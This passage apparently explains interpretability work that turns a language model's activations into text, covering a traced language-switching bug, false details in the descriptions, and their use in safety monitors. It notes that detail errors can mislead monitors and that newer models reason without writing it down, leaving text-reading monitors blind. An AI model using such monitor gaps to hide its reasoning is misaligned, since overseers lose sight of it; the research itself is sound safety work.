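These descriptions helped the researchers investigate a shortcut in a language model itself. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

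The training objective requires only that the reconstructor can use a description, not that the description is true. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be correct, so the researchers look for repetition.

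Errors in detail could be a serious problem for a monitor, because harmful and harmless requests often share a topic. A description that correctly mentions poison but gets the purpose wrong could make a toxicologist's question look like a murder plan, or the reverse. Researchers could measure this by giving a monitor descriptions from pairs of harmful and harmless conversations on the same topic.

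Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only its written reasoning could miss more. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier.
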